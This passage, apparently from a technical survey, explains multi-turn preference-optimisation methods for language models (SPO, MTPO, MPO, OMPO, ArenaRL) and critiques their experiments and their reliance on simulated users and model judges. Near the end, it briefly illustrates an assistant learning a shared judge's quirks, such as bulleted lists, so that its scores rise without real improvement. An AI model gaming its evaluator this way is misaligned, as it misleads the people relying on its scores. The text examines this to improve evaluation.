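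Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots, comparing it with training on a reward model that they kept retraining as the policy changed. In one problem, each of three groups had consistent preferences among three options, but their combined preferences formed a cycle. SPO came very close to the exact Nash policy, while the policy trained on the reward model settled on a single option, far from the Nash policy.

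They also built cyclic preferences for a four-legged robot on a flat surface. For any final position, one slightly further round the circle was preferred, and positions far from the centre were preferred to those close to it. During training, the robot's final positions moved round in full circles, so on average they matched the Nash policy. The weakness of a guarantee about averages is that the robot at any one checkpoint may favour a direction that another policy could easily beat.

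The other tests had mixed results. When preferences followed a true reward, SPO learned as fast as the reward-model method or faster on many tasks. When some verdicts were randomly wrong, SPO did about as well on some tasks and noticeably worse on others, probably because a reward model averages out errors. SPO did better when the goal was to collect as much reward as possible early in a run while staying below a limit in the last quarter. This advantage depended on the choice of baseline. The reward model scored each step separately, so it could not represent a rule about the whole run, but one that took the whole run as input could have.

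None of these experiments involved language models, as Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*.

### A Q-value based on preferences

Lang and colleagues used multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO) to train language models on verdicts about whole conversations. Their game uses the penalised win rate from the single-turn theory, P_τ(π ≻ π′), with the KL penalties measured over complete conversations. They prove that this game also has exactly one equilibrium. One step of the proof is specific to conversations. The minimax theorem they use requires that players can mix policies, for instance by tossing a coin before the conversation and following one of two policies throughout. A language model chooses one reply at a time and has no record of the coin toss. But a single policy can imitate the mixture by weighting the two policies' replies according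 to how likely each policy was to reach the current history. For example, if only one of the two opens with a question, the combined policy follows that one whenever the conversation began with a question.

MTPO evaluates each reply by its *preference-based Q-value*:

Q^{π,π′}(s_h, y_h) = E[ P(z ≻ π′) − τ Σ_{k≥h} KL(π ‖ μ)[s_k] ]

Here z is the finished conversation, and P(z ≻ π′) is the chance that it beats one generated using the opponent policy π′. The average is over the ways the conversation could continue if the model gives reply y_h and then follows π. The sum covers the penalties from the current turn onwards. Unlike a Q-value for rewards, which depends on one policy, this Q-value depends on both π and π′ because a conversation is judged only against an alternative.

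Suppose the model can ask a clarifying question or answer directly. Asking leads to a good ending, G, with probability 0.8 and a bad ending, B, with probability 0.2. Answering directly always leads to a middling ending, M. G beats M 90% of the time, M beats B 80% of the time, and G always beats B. The opponent asks half the time, so its conversations end in G 40% of the time, in B 10% and in M 50%. The endings' win rates against this opponent are

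- G: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75
- B: 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15
- M: 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.37

Without a penalty, asking therefore has a Q-value of 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.63, and answering directly has one of 0.37. A conversation in which the model asks and the user reacts badly will probably lose its comparison. Asking still has the higher Q-value, because the Q-value averages over the user's possible reactions.

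### Why the opponent starts from the first turn

The model's conversation continues from the current history, s_h, but the opponent's starts again from the opening prompt. The opponent starts over because the Nash policy has to do at least as well as every other policy, including those that would never have reached s_h.

Suppose the model has annoyed the user by asking a question and can now give a short answer or a thorough one. The conversation with the short answer beats the one with the thorough answer 60% of the time. Against a conversation in which the model answered directly at the start, the short answer wins 20% of the time and the thorough one 40%. The short answer therefore looks better against an opponent that starts from the same history and chooses between the same two answers, but the thorough one is the better choice if most of the opponent's conversations begin with a direct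 answer.

This reversal cannot happen when every ending has a fixed score, because the ending with the higher score does at least as well against any opponent. With general preferences, the best reply can depend on which conversations the opponent produces, so the comparison has to include conversations that took a different course from the start.

### From better replies to a better policy

Lang and colleagues link individual replies to the overall win rate through a *value-difference lemma*. If π is the current policy, π′ a new one and π̄ any opponent, then

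P_τ(π′ ≻ π̄) − P_τ(π ≻ π̄) = E_{π′} Σ_h [ Σ_y (π′(y | s_h) − π(y | s_h)) Q^{π,π̄}(s_h, y) + τ KL(π ‖ μ)[s_h] − τ KL(π′ ‖ μ)[s_h] ]

The left side is the new policy's overall gain against the opponent. For each history that the new policy reaches, the right side measures how much probability the policy has moved towards replies with high Q-values and subtracts any increase in the penalty. In the example, switching from asking half the time to always asking gains 0.5 × 0.63 − 0.5 × 0.37, or 0.13. This matches the increase in win rate against the old policy, from 0.5 to 0.63.

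The lemma means that an algorithm can improve the policy separately at each history and still be sure of improving it overall against the same opponent. MTPO does this with the update

π_{t+1}(y | s) = μ(y | s)^{ητ} π_t(y | s)^{1−ητ} exp(η Q^{π_t,π_t}(s, y)) / Z(s)

This update is online mirror descent from the previous section, with the Q-value in place of a reply's immediate win rate. The two updates are the same for a one-turn conversation.

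In the example, one update with a step size of 1 and no penalty multiplies the odds of asking by exp(0.63 − 0.37), or 1.30, which raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.565. The gap between the two Q-values stays at 0.26 however often the opponent asks, so further updates push the probability towards 1. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that asks half the time, the probability settles at 0.93.

### The convergence theorem

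With step sizes of η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), MTPO guarantees that

KL(π⋆ ‖ π_t) ≤ 32 H Q̄² / (τ²(t + 1))

where π⋆ is the equilibrium and Q̄ is a bound on the size of the Q-values. Lang and colleagues show that Q̄ is at most the larger of 1 and 4τH log(1/μ_min), where μ_min is the smallest probability above zero that the reference policy gives any reply.

The proof applies the standard mirror-descent inequality at each history and adds up the results, weighting each history by how often the equilibrium policy reaches it. The value-difference lemma turns the remaining terms into the current policy's score against itself minus the equilibrium policy's score against the current policy. This difference is never positive, and the rest of the proof follows the one for Nash-MD.

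For text, the bound is extremely loose. With τ = 0.1, H = 10 and Q̄ = 80, it is about 2 × 10⁸/(t + 1). These values correspond to a least likely reply with a probability of about two in a billion. The untrained reference policy already has a divergence of at most 1/(2τ), or 5, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement on it until after about 40 million iterations. A version in the appendix with smaller constants reduces this to 2.6 million. Ordinary replies of a few dozen tokens can be much less likely than two in a billion, which would make either bound worse. The theorem also assumes exact Q-values for every reply at every history.

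Lang et al. call this the first guarantee for the multi-turn setting. Wang et al. and Swamy et al. had already proved that self-play can find approximate Nash policies over several steps, so the main advance is that the latest policy converges, not only an average of the policies.

They also analyse a variant called MTPO-τ, in which a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies plays against itself. Here τ is the mixing weight, not the weight of the KL penalty. MTPO-τ extends Nash-MD to conversations, and its bound has the same form as MTPO's, with a constant of 9 instead of 32. Nash-MD's bound for single replies does not depend on how many replies are possible, but this advantage disappears over several turns because the Q-values then include penalties for later turns. These penalties can be very large if the policy moves towards replies that the reference policy almost never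 gives.

### The trained version

To train a real model, Lang and colleagues have the current policy hold two conversations for each opening prompt. A preference model estimates the probability that the first conversation is better. At each turn, a critic predicts the result from the history so far, which helps divide the credit among the replies. A policy-gradient step then makes the better replies more likely. As with Nash-MD, the trained version departs from the theorem. It omits the term that keeps each policy close to the previous one and relies on the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

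Unlike REFUEL, MTPO never has to restart a conversation from the middle, so two different people could in principle hold the two conversations it compares. But training for 50,000 steps needs far more conversations than people could supply, and language models played the users in all the experiments.

The same framework gives a multi-turn version of RLHF. A Bradley–Terry reward model scores the finished conversation, and that score replaces the win rate in the Q-value. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, so multi-turn RLHF is a useful baseline for testing pairwise preferences.

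### Education Dialogue

Lang and colleagues created Education Dialogue, a task in which a model teaches a student a topic such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution. Each student prefers a way of learning, for instance lectures or hands-on activities, and may become anxious or rude if the teacher uses another. The teacher does not know the preference in advance, so it has to notice the student's reactions and adapt.

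Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, wrote the original conversations. The researchers used them to fine-tune two smaller T5 models, one as the teacher and one as the student. Gemini Ultra then compared pairs of conversations between these models, and the researchers trained the reward model and the preference model on its choices. The instructions given to Gemini Ultra described good teaching as clear and enthusiastic, with active students who feel comfortable asking questions.

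The single-turn baselines learned from comparisons of two replies to the same history. In one version, Gemini Ultra predicted which reply would lead to a better conversation. In the other, the conversation continued from each reply, and Gemini Ultra compared the two completed conversations. Lang and colleagues trained an RLHF policy and a Nash-MD policy on each kind of data. They ran each method three times and used Flan-T5 XL, a smaller model, as the judge.

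| Win rate (%) by type of feedback | RLHF against the starting model | Nash method against the starting model | Nash method against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies, predicted effect | 83.6 | 65.3 | 37.2 |
| Single replies, both conversations continued | 80.3 | 67.6 | 43.2 |
| Whole conversations (MTPO) | 78.8 | 90.9 | 56.7 |
| Whole conversations (MTPO-τ) | 78.8 | 90.7 | 58.8 |

In direct comparisons, MTPO and MTPO-τ beat every single-turn method, winning 60% to 76% of the time. The evidence for multi-turn RLHF is less clear, because it beat single-turn RLHF in about 60% of direct comparisons but did slightly worse than single-turn RLHF against the starting model. Its results also varied the most between runs, with standard deviations of 3 to 8 percentage points against the other trained models.

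Lang and colleagues then compared the main methods at two model sizes, with Gemini Ultra as the judge.

| Win rate (%) with Gemini Ultra as judge | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn RLHF against the starting model | 79.4 | 70.5 |
| Multi-turn RLHF against the starting model | 83.6 | 89.9 |
| MTPO-τ against the starting model | 91.4 | 95.9 |
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8 | 82.0 |
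| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2 | 86.1 |

These differences are large compared with the sampling error, which is only about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 conversations per comparison, but the results don't include the variation between training runs. MTPO-τ also beat single-turn RLHF 72% of the time at the smaller size and 93% or 95% at the larger one (the two published figures for that comparison don't add up to 100%). The gap may have grown partly because the baseline was weaker, since single-turn RLHF did worse against its starting model at the larger size.

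MTPO-τ's lead over multi-turn RLHF was larger when Gemini Ultra judged the conversations than when Flan-T5 did. Since Gemini Ultra also supplied the training labels, this shows that MTPO-τ learned Gemini Ultra's preferences better, which was the experiment's stated aim. It doesn't show that people would prefer MTPO-τ's conversations or that real students would learn more from them.

### Why Nash training lost with single-turn feedback

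With feedback on single replies, the Nash methods did clearly worse than RLHF. Lang and colleagues suspect that the learned models were inaccurate, because it is hard to tell how one reply will affect a whole conversation. If so, Nash-MD moved towards the equilibrium of a faulty preference model, while RLHF did less damage because it stayed closer to the starting policy.

This is a plausible conjecture, but it fits less well with the second baseline, where Gemini Ultra saw how both conversations ended. Those labels took consequences into account, though each came from only one continuation of each reply. They also became outdated during training, because the best reply at one turn depends on how the model will behave at later turns. A direct test would measure how accurate each preference and reward model is on the trained policies' conversations, and how far each policy moved from its starting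 point.

The Nash objective helped only when the feedback covered whole conversations. Whatever the cause, this is evidence against Nash objectives being better in general.

### What the comparison leaves open

Lang and colleagues say MTPO's lead over multi-turn RLHF was to be expected, because Gemini Ultra's preferences did not come from a reward. They do not report how often those preferences formed cycles, so the lead could have other causes. The preference model compares two conversations directly, which may make small differences easier to detect. The reward model, fitted to conversations from the starting policy, could also become less reliable as the trained policy's conversations grew different from them.

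Tuning is another possible cause. Lang and colleagues tried six penalty weights for every method, but they also tried four mixing weights for the preference-based methods. They chose a different penalty weight for each of multi-turn RLHF, MTPO and MTPO-τ, ranging from 0.0025 to 0.01, so the penalty for moving away from the reference policy was weaker for some methods than for others.

MTPO-τ won 56% of its direct comparisons with MTPO, but the different penalties also affect this result. Lang and colleagues say that both methods converge to the same equilibrium, but this is true only if the methods use the same penalty weight. They suggest that MTPO-τ did better because its mixture is more random, so the two conversations it compares differ more and the verdict is more informative.

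The comparison between single-turn and multi-turn methods also changes several things at once. Multi-turn methods use labels for whole conversations rather than single replies, and they train each reply for its effect on later turns. Gao and colleagues varied such choices one at a time in the REFUEL experiments, but only with scalar rewards.

### Car Dealer

The second task helps separate some of these explanations because it has a true reward. In Car Dealer, from the LMRL-Gym benchmark, one model tries to sell a car for the highest possible price to another model playing the customer. Flan-T5 then reads the sale price from the finished conversation. For MTPO, the researchers turned prices into preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula, so a scalar reward describes these preferences perfectly.

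The experiments tested two kinds of feedback. In the first, the policy received the true prices, or the preferences calculated from them, throughout training. In the second, a reward model or preference model trained on comparisons guided the policy.

| Average reward over five runs | True prices or preferences | Model learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based training | 58.4 | 53.2 |
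| MTPO | 57.1 | 58.6 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend at most 0.3 in either direction. With true feedback, MTPO did almost as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, although each comparison contains less information than a price. The small shortfall could also reflect the methods' different goals. Customers are unpredictable, so the policy that wins the most comparisons may not earn the highest average price.

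MTPO's 5.4-point lead over RLHF with learned models is more surprising, because the Bradley–Terry assumption was exactly right in this task. The lead therefore cannot come from representing cycles. Lang and colleagues suggest that preference models may generalise better than reward models, perhaps because they depend less on which policy produced the training data. Better generalisation could also explain some or all of MTPO's lead in Education Dialogue.

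MTPO did 1.5 points better with a learned preference model than with the true preferences. The learned model contains no information about prices that the true preferences lack, so differences of this size probably come more from tuning or the smoothness of the feedback than from the quality of the objective.

Lang and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They tested two invented tasks, and their largest model had 3 billion parameters.

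### Larger tests since 2024

As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of MTPO on a larger, more recent model. Tsai and colleagues' November 2026 study of Direct Nash Optimization, the newest careful test of a method designed for general preferences, still used single replies rather than whole conversations.

The closest larger experiment is *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B as an agent that plans trips and writes research reports, using tools such as web search. A model judge compares pairs of complete attempts at the same task. In the most thorough version, the judge compares every attempt with every other attempt from the current policy, and an attempt's score is the share of comparisons it wins, which is essentially SPO's reward. The method then converts the scores into ranks and uses the ranks as rewards in GRPO-style training.

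They argue for comparisons because scoring attempts one at a time works less well as a policy improves, whether or not preferences contain cycles. The attempts become more alike, and the judge gives nearly all of them scores between 0.8 and 0.9. Its random errors are then about as large as the real differences. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies these errors when the scores are close together. A judge that sees two attempts together may still be able to tell which is better.

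Comparing every pair among eight attempts takes 28 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues also tried a knockout tournament, seeded by first comparing each attempt with a reference attempt, which takes 14 comparisons in total. On travel planning, the tournament worked almost as well. The agent trained with it beat a set of reference plans 32.5% of the time, compared with 32.9% for the agent trained with the full set of comparisons and 16.4% for the agent before this training.

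In the main experiment, the tournament method won 41.8% of comparisons on travel planning. GRPO with scalar scores won 16.4%, no more than the starting model. On research reports, the tournament method won 64.3% and GRPO won 25.2%, counting only the tasks on which each agent produced a valid answer. The tournament method produced a valid answer on 99% of tasks, and GRPO on 17%.

These results support comparing complete attempts, but they don't isolate the effect of comparison because the tournament judge read the agent's reasoning and tool use as well as the final answer, while the judge for GRPO read only the final answer. The tournament also forces all attempts into a single order, so the method does not look for an equilibrium and cannot preserve cyclic preferences. In addition, the agent interacted with tools rather than a person whose reactions could change. *ArenaFlow* (2026) keeps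 the tournament but uses the resulting rank only as a starting point for assigning finer credit to parts of an attempt.

*Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent* (2025) found less benefit from whole-conversation feedback when training a chatbot that recommends products. Ordinary fine-tuning and KTO, which learns from outputs labelled good or bad, improved the chatbot only a little when trained on 1,000 complete conversations. The paper's own method, which compares replies at individual turns, did much better with 500 conversations. The result is not a direct test of MTPO, because neither whole-conversation method was a Nash method or had a critic to divide the credit among replies. But it does suggest that when conversations are scarce, one verdict on each may be too little to show the model which replies to change. Feedback on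 individual turns did not always help either, as two other turn-level methods, which simulated alternative continuations, made the chatbot worse.

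## Preference feedback at every turn

In MTPO, a judge compares each pair of conversations once, after the last turn. Wu and colleagues propose that the judge compare them after every turn and that training maximise the sum of the verdicts. Their main reason is that the end of a conversation can reveal little about the quality of its beginning. If a user's second question has little to do with the first, the later exchanges only add noise to a judgement of the first reply. They also point out that a chain of reasoning with a wrong step can still reach the right answer, so checking only the answer misses the mistake. This second point matters less for MTPO, because its judge reads both complete transcripts.

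### The summed-preference game

Two copies of the model start from the same prompt, and each talks to its own user. After turn h, a judge reads both conversations so far. A policy's score against an opponent is

J(π, π′) = E Σ_h P((s_h, y_h) ≻ (s′_h, y′_h))

where s_h and y_h are the first player's history and reply, and the primes mark the opponent's. The two players' scores always add up to H, so the value of the game is H/2, and a Nash policy is one against which no other policy scores more than that. If only the last verdict counts, this becomes the end-of-conversation game. Otherwise early replies weigh more, because a bad first reply can cost the player all H comparisons, whereas the last reply affects only one.

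As in the game that Wang and colleagues defined, neither player sees the other's conversation. Most results on Markov games assume that both players see the same state. An algorithm can then work backwards, finding the equilibrium for every state at the last turn and using those values to solve the turn before. Here the state would be a pair of histories, and each player sees only one of them. A player's best reply at the last turn therefore depends on how often the opponent reaches each history. That depends on the opponent's earlier replies, so an algorithm can't solve the last turn first.

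### MPO

Multi-step Preference Optimization (MPO), which is unrelated to the MPO in the EGPO experiments, averages over the conversation that the player can't see:

π_{t+1}(y | s) = π_t(y | s) exp(η Q_t(s, y)) / Z(s)

For a history s at turn h, Q_t(s, y) is the expected sum of the verdicts from turn h to the end if the model gives reply y now and then follows π_t. The opponent also follows π_t. As in MTPO, it starts from the opening prompt, and the expectation averages over all the histories it might have reached by turn h. A value-difference lemma like MTPO's links these Q-values to the total score. Unlike MTPO's update, this one has no term that pulls the policy towards a reference policy.

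### What optimism adds

MPO adjusts to the opponent it has just played, but in self-play the opponent changes with every update. Optimistic Multi-step Preference Optimization (OMPO) extrapolates from the last two opponents to the next one. For a single turn, its update is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η[2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1})]) / Z

If a reply's win rate rose from 0.50 to 0.55, OMPO uses 0.60. This is equivalent to OMWU, the optimistic single-turn method.

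For several turns, OMPO works with the occupancy measure d_h(s, y), the probability that the model reaches history s at turn h and gives reply y. The score is then

J(π, π′) = Σ_h Σ d_h(s, y) d′_h(s′, y′) P((s, y) ≻ (s′, y′))

where the second sum runs over both players' histories and replies. This expression is linear in each player's occupancy measure, which the analysis of optimistic methods requires. Written in terms of reply probabilities, the same score would contain products over all the turns so far. The occupancy measure has to be consistent from turn to turn, because a model can reach a history only through the replies and user messages that lead to it. Dividing d_h(s, y) by the total for history s gives back an ordinary policy.

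In one version, the update again reweights each reply by an exponential of its Q-value, which is now computed from the extrapolated verdicts. The step size at turn h is η/(H − h + 1), so in a five-turn conversation the first reply's step size is a fifth of the last reply's. As in SPO, one model can play both sides.

### The two guarantees

To ensure that no opponent gains more than ε in total score, the theorems require at most

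- MPO: 16H⁴ log(1/π_min)/ε² updates;
- OMPO: 10H log(1/d_min)/(ηε) updates, with η at most about 0.7.

Here π_min is the smallest probability that the reference policy assigns to any reply, and d_min is the smallest probability that it reaches any particular history and gives any particular reply there. The bound for SPO, which uses only a final verdict, grows as H²/ε². Part of MPO's extra factor of H² arises because the summed score runs from 0 to H.

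Optimism improves the dependence on ε. With ordinary updates, the total regret can grow in proportion to √T, so the average regret falls as 1/√T. With optimistic updates, the forecast errors are small when the opponent moves slowly, and a term in the proof that grows with the policy's own movement offsets them. The total regret therefore stays below a constant, and the average falls as 1/T.

In a five-turn conversation with 1,000 equally likely replies per turn and predictable user messages, MPO needs about 28 million updates to bring the possible gain down to 0.01 per turn, and OMPO needs about 49,000. Long conversations need more updates than the factor of H in OMPO's bound suggests, because d_min is a product over turns and shrinks exponentially as turns are added. The guarantees for MPO and OMPO assume exact Q-values and cover an average of all the policies, whereas MTPO's theorem covers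 the latest one.

In ten small random gridworlds, where a program could compute the Q-values exactly, OMPO came very close to equilibrium after about 100 updates, while MPO took about 2,000.

### Tests on conversations

The main language-model test used *MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,388 dialogues covering 13 kinds of task. GPT-4 wrote the dialogues and people selected the good ones. Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three iterations, using an existing preference model, PairRM, as the judge. GPT-4o mini then rated every reply from 1 to 10. Before this training, the model averaged 6.22.

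| Average score | Verdicts used in training | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated DPO | Complete conversations | 6.36 | 6.33 | 5.39 |
| Step-DPO | Each turn | 6.43 | 6.55 | 6.44 |
| SPPO | Complete conversations | 6.48 | 6.54 | 6.58 |
| MPO | Each turn | 6.63 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| OMPO | Each turn | same as MPO | 6.74 | 6.78 |

At their best iterations, Step-DPO leads DPO by 0.19 points and MPO leads SPPO by 0.16, so per-turn verdicts seem to help with either kind of loss. But DPO and SPPO can't divide the credit for a conversation among its replies, so the comparison doesn't show that per-turn verdicts would beat a method that can, such as MTPO. OMPO leads MPO by only 0.04 points, and the scores have no error bars, so its faster convergence in gridworlds made little visible difference here.

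OMPO's largest gain over the untrained model was 1.16 points, in reformatting an earlier answer. OMPO gained 0.37 points in asking for clarification, which should benefit most from planning ahead, while Step-DPO gained up to 0.57.

In the mathematics experiments, each reasoning step counted as a turn. OMPO raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 85.6% to 87.8% on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and from 55.4% to 57.9% on the harder MATH. MPO reached 87.3% and 57.9%. A version of Step-DPO that used GPT-4 to locate the first wrong step scored 86.8% and 58.4%. The OMPO and MPO runs used feedback only at the end of each solution, so they don't show whether feedback at every step helps.

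### How much look-ahead the tests needed

The trained versions also simplify the Q-value. In the conversation test, MPO judges a reply by comparing it with other replies to the same history, ignoring everything that follows. This removes the sum over later turns and makes the method close to SPPO applied separately at every turn. The good scores are therefore not evidence for the summed-preference objective.

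Wu and colleagues also tried an estimate that used the whole continuation. Its win rate against the untrained model was slightly higher in the first two iterations and about the same after the third. Using only the final verdict scored lower after one iteration, at 6.46 against 6.63 for the current turn alone. But it did better on four of the 13 tasks, including general reasoning (5.54 against 5.26), where the user and the model work through a problem over several turns.

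Looking ahead added little on this benchmark. Much of the benefit may come simply from training the model on later turns. Bai and colleagues found that ordinary preference training, which uses mostly single-turn data, changed three models' scores on the benchmark by between −0.06 and +0.16 points, though they used a different judge and scoring rule.

The benchmark is poorly suited to measuring the value of planning, because the user's messages were scripted in advance. The model wrote its own replies in the test, but asking a good question could not get a more useful answer from the user. Some scripted messages may not even make sense in context. In the self-correction task, for example, the user objects to a mistake in the previous reply that the model may never have made. The same Mistral model scored 8.16 on this task with the scripted replies in its history and 4.12 with its own, although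 the judge and the scoring rule also differed.

Look-ahead has more information to use when simulated users react, but in the counselling experiment by Baruch and colleagues, the gain from look-ahead was not statistically significant overall.

### Do more verdicts teach more?

Five verdicts on a pair of conversations should contain more information than one. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) measures the benefit in a setting where a learner gets one verdict for each of m equal segments of a run. With yes-or-no verdicts, the bounds on regret depend on

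exp(H r_max / (2m))

where r_max is the largest reward for one step. For H = 10 and r_max = 1, this factor is 148 with one verdict and 1.6 with ten. The reason is presumably that when total rewards are large, the verdict on a whole run is nearly always the same and so reveals little. If each segment instead gets the sum of its rewards, extra segments help much less.

How a developer collects data matters too. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from a fixed set of recorded runs is statistically no harder with final scores than with scores for every step, apart from factors that grow polynomially with H, provided that the data cover the policies of interest. The result extends to comparisons of complete runs if these follow the Bradley–Terry model. But the guarantee is weak for dialogue with either kind of feedback, because the history contains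 the whole conversation and the data would have to cover every conversation that those policies might produce.

MPO and MTPO collect new conversations as they learn. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for learners that have to explore in this way, there are problems on which feedback at each step works but final scores alone can fail badly. In principle, this favours feedback at every turn.

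The argument assumes that the judgments at each turn are reliable. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) observe that in driving or robotics it is often easier to say whether a complete run was good than to score each step. They prove that an agent can learn from one such judgment per run. In mathematics, where people can check each step, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that step-by-step feedback produced clearly better reward models than feedback on outcomes.

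*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge complete attempts and found that the models also became better at locating the first error. The improvement was smaller for agents' tasks than for mathematics, because an agent can fail by leaving something out, without taking any clearly wrong step. Conversation is more like agents' tasks in this respect, since a model can fail by never asking about something important.

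### When a good start beats a good outcome

Summing the verdicts does not answer the objection from Shani and colleagues, who developed MTPO, that a reply's value depends on what comes later. Suppose a student is stuck on an exercise, and the model can give the solution or a hint. After the first turn, judges prefer the conversation with the solution 80% of the time. The student then tries a similar exercise. A student who got the hint usually solves it, while one who got the solution needs help again. Judges who read both complete conversations prefer the one with the hint 65% of the time.

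| Chance of winning | After turn 1 | After turn 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | 0.80 | 0.35 | 1.15 |
| Hint | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

The Nash policy of the summed game always gives the solution, and the Nash policy for the final verdict always gives the hint. If the current policy gives each half the time and η = 1, an MPO update multiplies the odds of giving the solution by 1.16. MTPO without a penalty would multiply them by 0.86, and the simplified MPO, which accounts only for the current turn, would multiply them by 1.35.

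A response that starts slowly can still have the higher total if its benefits appear early enough. In a five-turn session, if the hint won 20% of comparisons on the first turn and 65% on each later turn, it would lead by 2.8 to 2.2. But if it won only 40% on each of the first four turns, it would have to win more than 90% on the last turn to lead.

The better goal depends on how people use the model. If a user is equally likely to leave after any turn, the sum divided by H is the chance that the conversation is the better one when they leave. Summing also makes sense for a series of unrelated questions. For tutoring or negotiation, where the turns serve one purpose, the final verdict is closer to what the user wants.

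One bad reply can lower people's rating of a whole dialogue by more than an average of the turns would suggest. Bai and colleagues had five experts rate 100 dialogues and compared the ratings with GPT-4's scores for individual turns. Scoring each dialogue by its lowest-scoring turn gave 87% agreement with the experts, while averaging the turns gave 75%. A judge who reads the whole transcript can take the effect of a bad reply into account.

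A developer can also combine the two kinds of feedback. *POLO* (2025), a method for designing drug molecules, adds a weighted turn-level term to the score for the whole run. In the tutoring example, adding the first verdict, weighted below one half, to the final one would still favour the hint. Wu and colleagues suggest averaging the current and final verdicts, which in this example would favour the solution, as the sum does.

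Another possibility is to reward the change in the verdict at each turn. Let P_h be the chance of winning after turn h, with P_0 = 1/2 because both conversations start from the same prompt. Then

Σ_h (P_h − P_{h−1}) = P_H − 1/2

so the total depends only on the final verdict. The solution would earn 0.30 at the first turn and lose 0.45 at the second. Jia and colleagues prove a related result for scalar rewards. Using a policy's advantages as the reward for each step leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas using its Q-values can lead to a policy that falls short of the best by at least a third of the maximum score. A Q-value already includes the rewards of later steps, so adding up Q-values counts those rewards repeatedly.

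Rewarding changes would still provide feedback at every turn without changing the goal, but only if training counts the later turns. A method that uses only the current turn would still learn to give the solution because of the 0.30 gain.

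## Simulated users and model judges as evidence

Nearly all published tests of multi-turn preference learning use language models in place of human users and judges. This makes the tests affordable, but the results are only as reliable as the models' imitation of those people.

### Why training needs a partner that responds

When a model's reply differs from the one in a recorded conversation, the user messages that follow may no longer fit, so multi-turn training needs a partner who can respond to the new reply.

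Having people provide the answers would be slow and expensive. In the user study in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), participants took a median of 78 seconds to write a message and earned the equivalent of $15 an hour. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) used opening requests from 100,000 sampled conversations to train a small assistant. At those rates, having people write four follow-up messages for each request would take about 8,700 hours and cost about $130,000. GRPO would multiply both figures because it needs several conversations per request. Early in training, people would also have to talk to a model that might behave badly.

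### Three jobs for a language model

An experiment can use a model to play the user, to provide the preferences used in training, and to judge the trained assistant.

| Experiment | Simulated user | Source of preferences | Judge of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFUEL, from Gao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B-it | ArmoRM | GPT-4 |
| Education Dialogue, from Shani and colleagues | T5, fine-tuned on Gemini Ultra's conversations | Gemini Ultra | Gemini Ultra and Flan-T5 XL |
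| Counselling with look-ahead, from Baruch and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Suh and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.1 | Three other models, and people |
| Naous and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | The simulated user or Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

An unrealistic simulated user puts the assistant in the wrong situations, and a poor source of preferences rewards the wrong replies. A good judge would reveal either problem, but not if the same model also simulated the user or supplied the preferences. Suppose a judge gives higher scores to replies with bulleted lists, which people don't care about. If that judge also supplied the training preferences, the assistant will have learned to write lists, and its final test scores will rise even though an unbiased judge would find no improvement.

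If the same model also plays the user, as in the counselling experiment, the assistant has even more opportunity to adapt to that model's quirks.

### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 simulated ones on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests. The simulated users made the tasks easier and gave uniformly positive feedback, whereas real users expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to.

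*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared how often a single agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded with real and simulated users. It succeeded in 63.6% of its interactions with real users, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when a leading commercial model played the user. With two small, general-purpose models as the user, its success rate was about 15 points lower than with people. Developers train chat models to be explicit and helpful, and the models tend to behave the same way when they play a user, whereas real users leave things out, lose patience and change their minds.

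The errors also depend on the task and the speaker. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for τ-bench's retail tasks. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Replacing one user model with another changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

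Testing two training methods with the same simulated user may rank them correctly even if the simulator is imperfect, but the ranking could be wrong if one method exploits the simulator's quirks more than the other does.

### Does a better simulator produce a better assistant?

Suh and colleagues tested this by changing only the simulated user. They trained a Qwen2.5 assistant with 3 billion parameters using GRPO, on conversations of up to five turns. Two model judges scored each complete conversation. The simplest simulator was a chat model told to play a person with a certain goal. Other versions added a real opening message or a persona, such as an impatient user. The most realistic was the same model fine-tuned on messages that people wrote to ChatGPT.

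| Simulated user during training | Win rate (%) against the untrained assistant, model judges | Same comparison, human judges |
|---|---|---|
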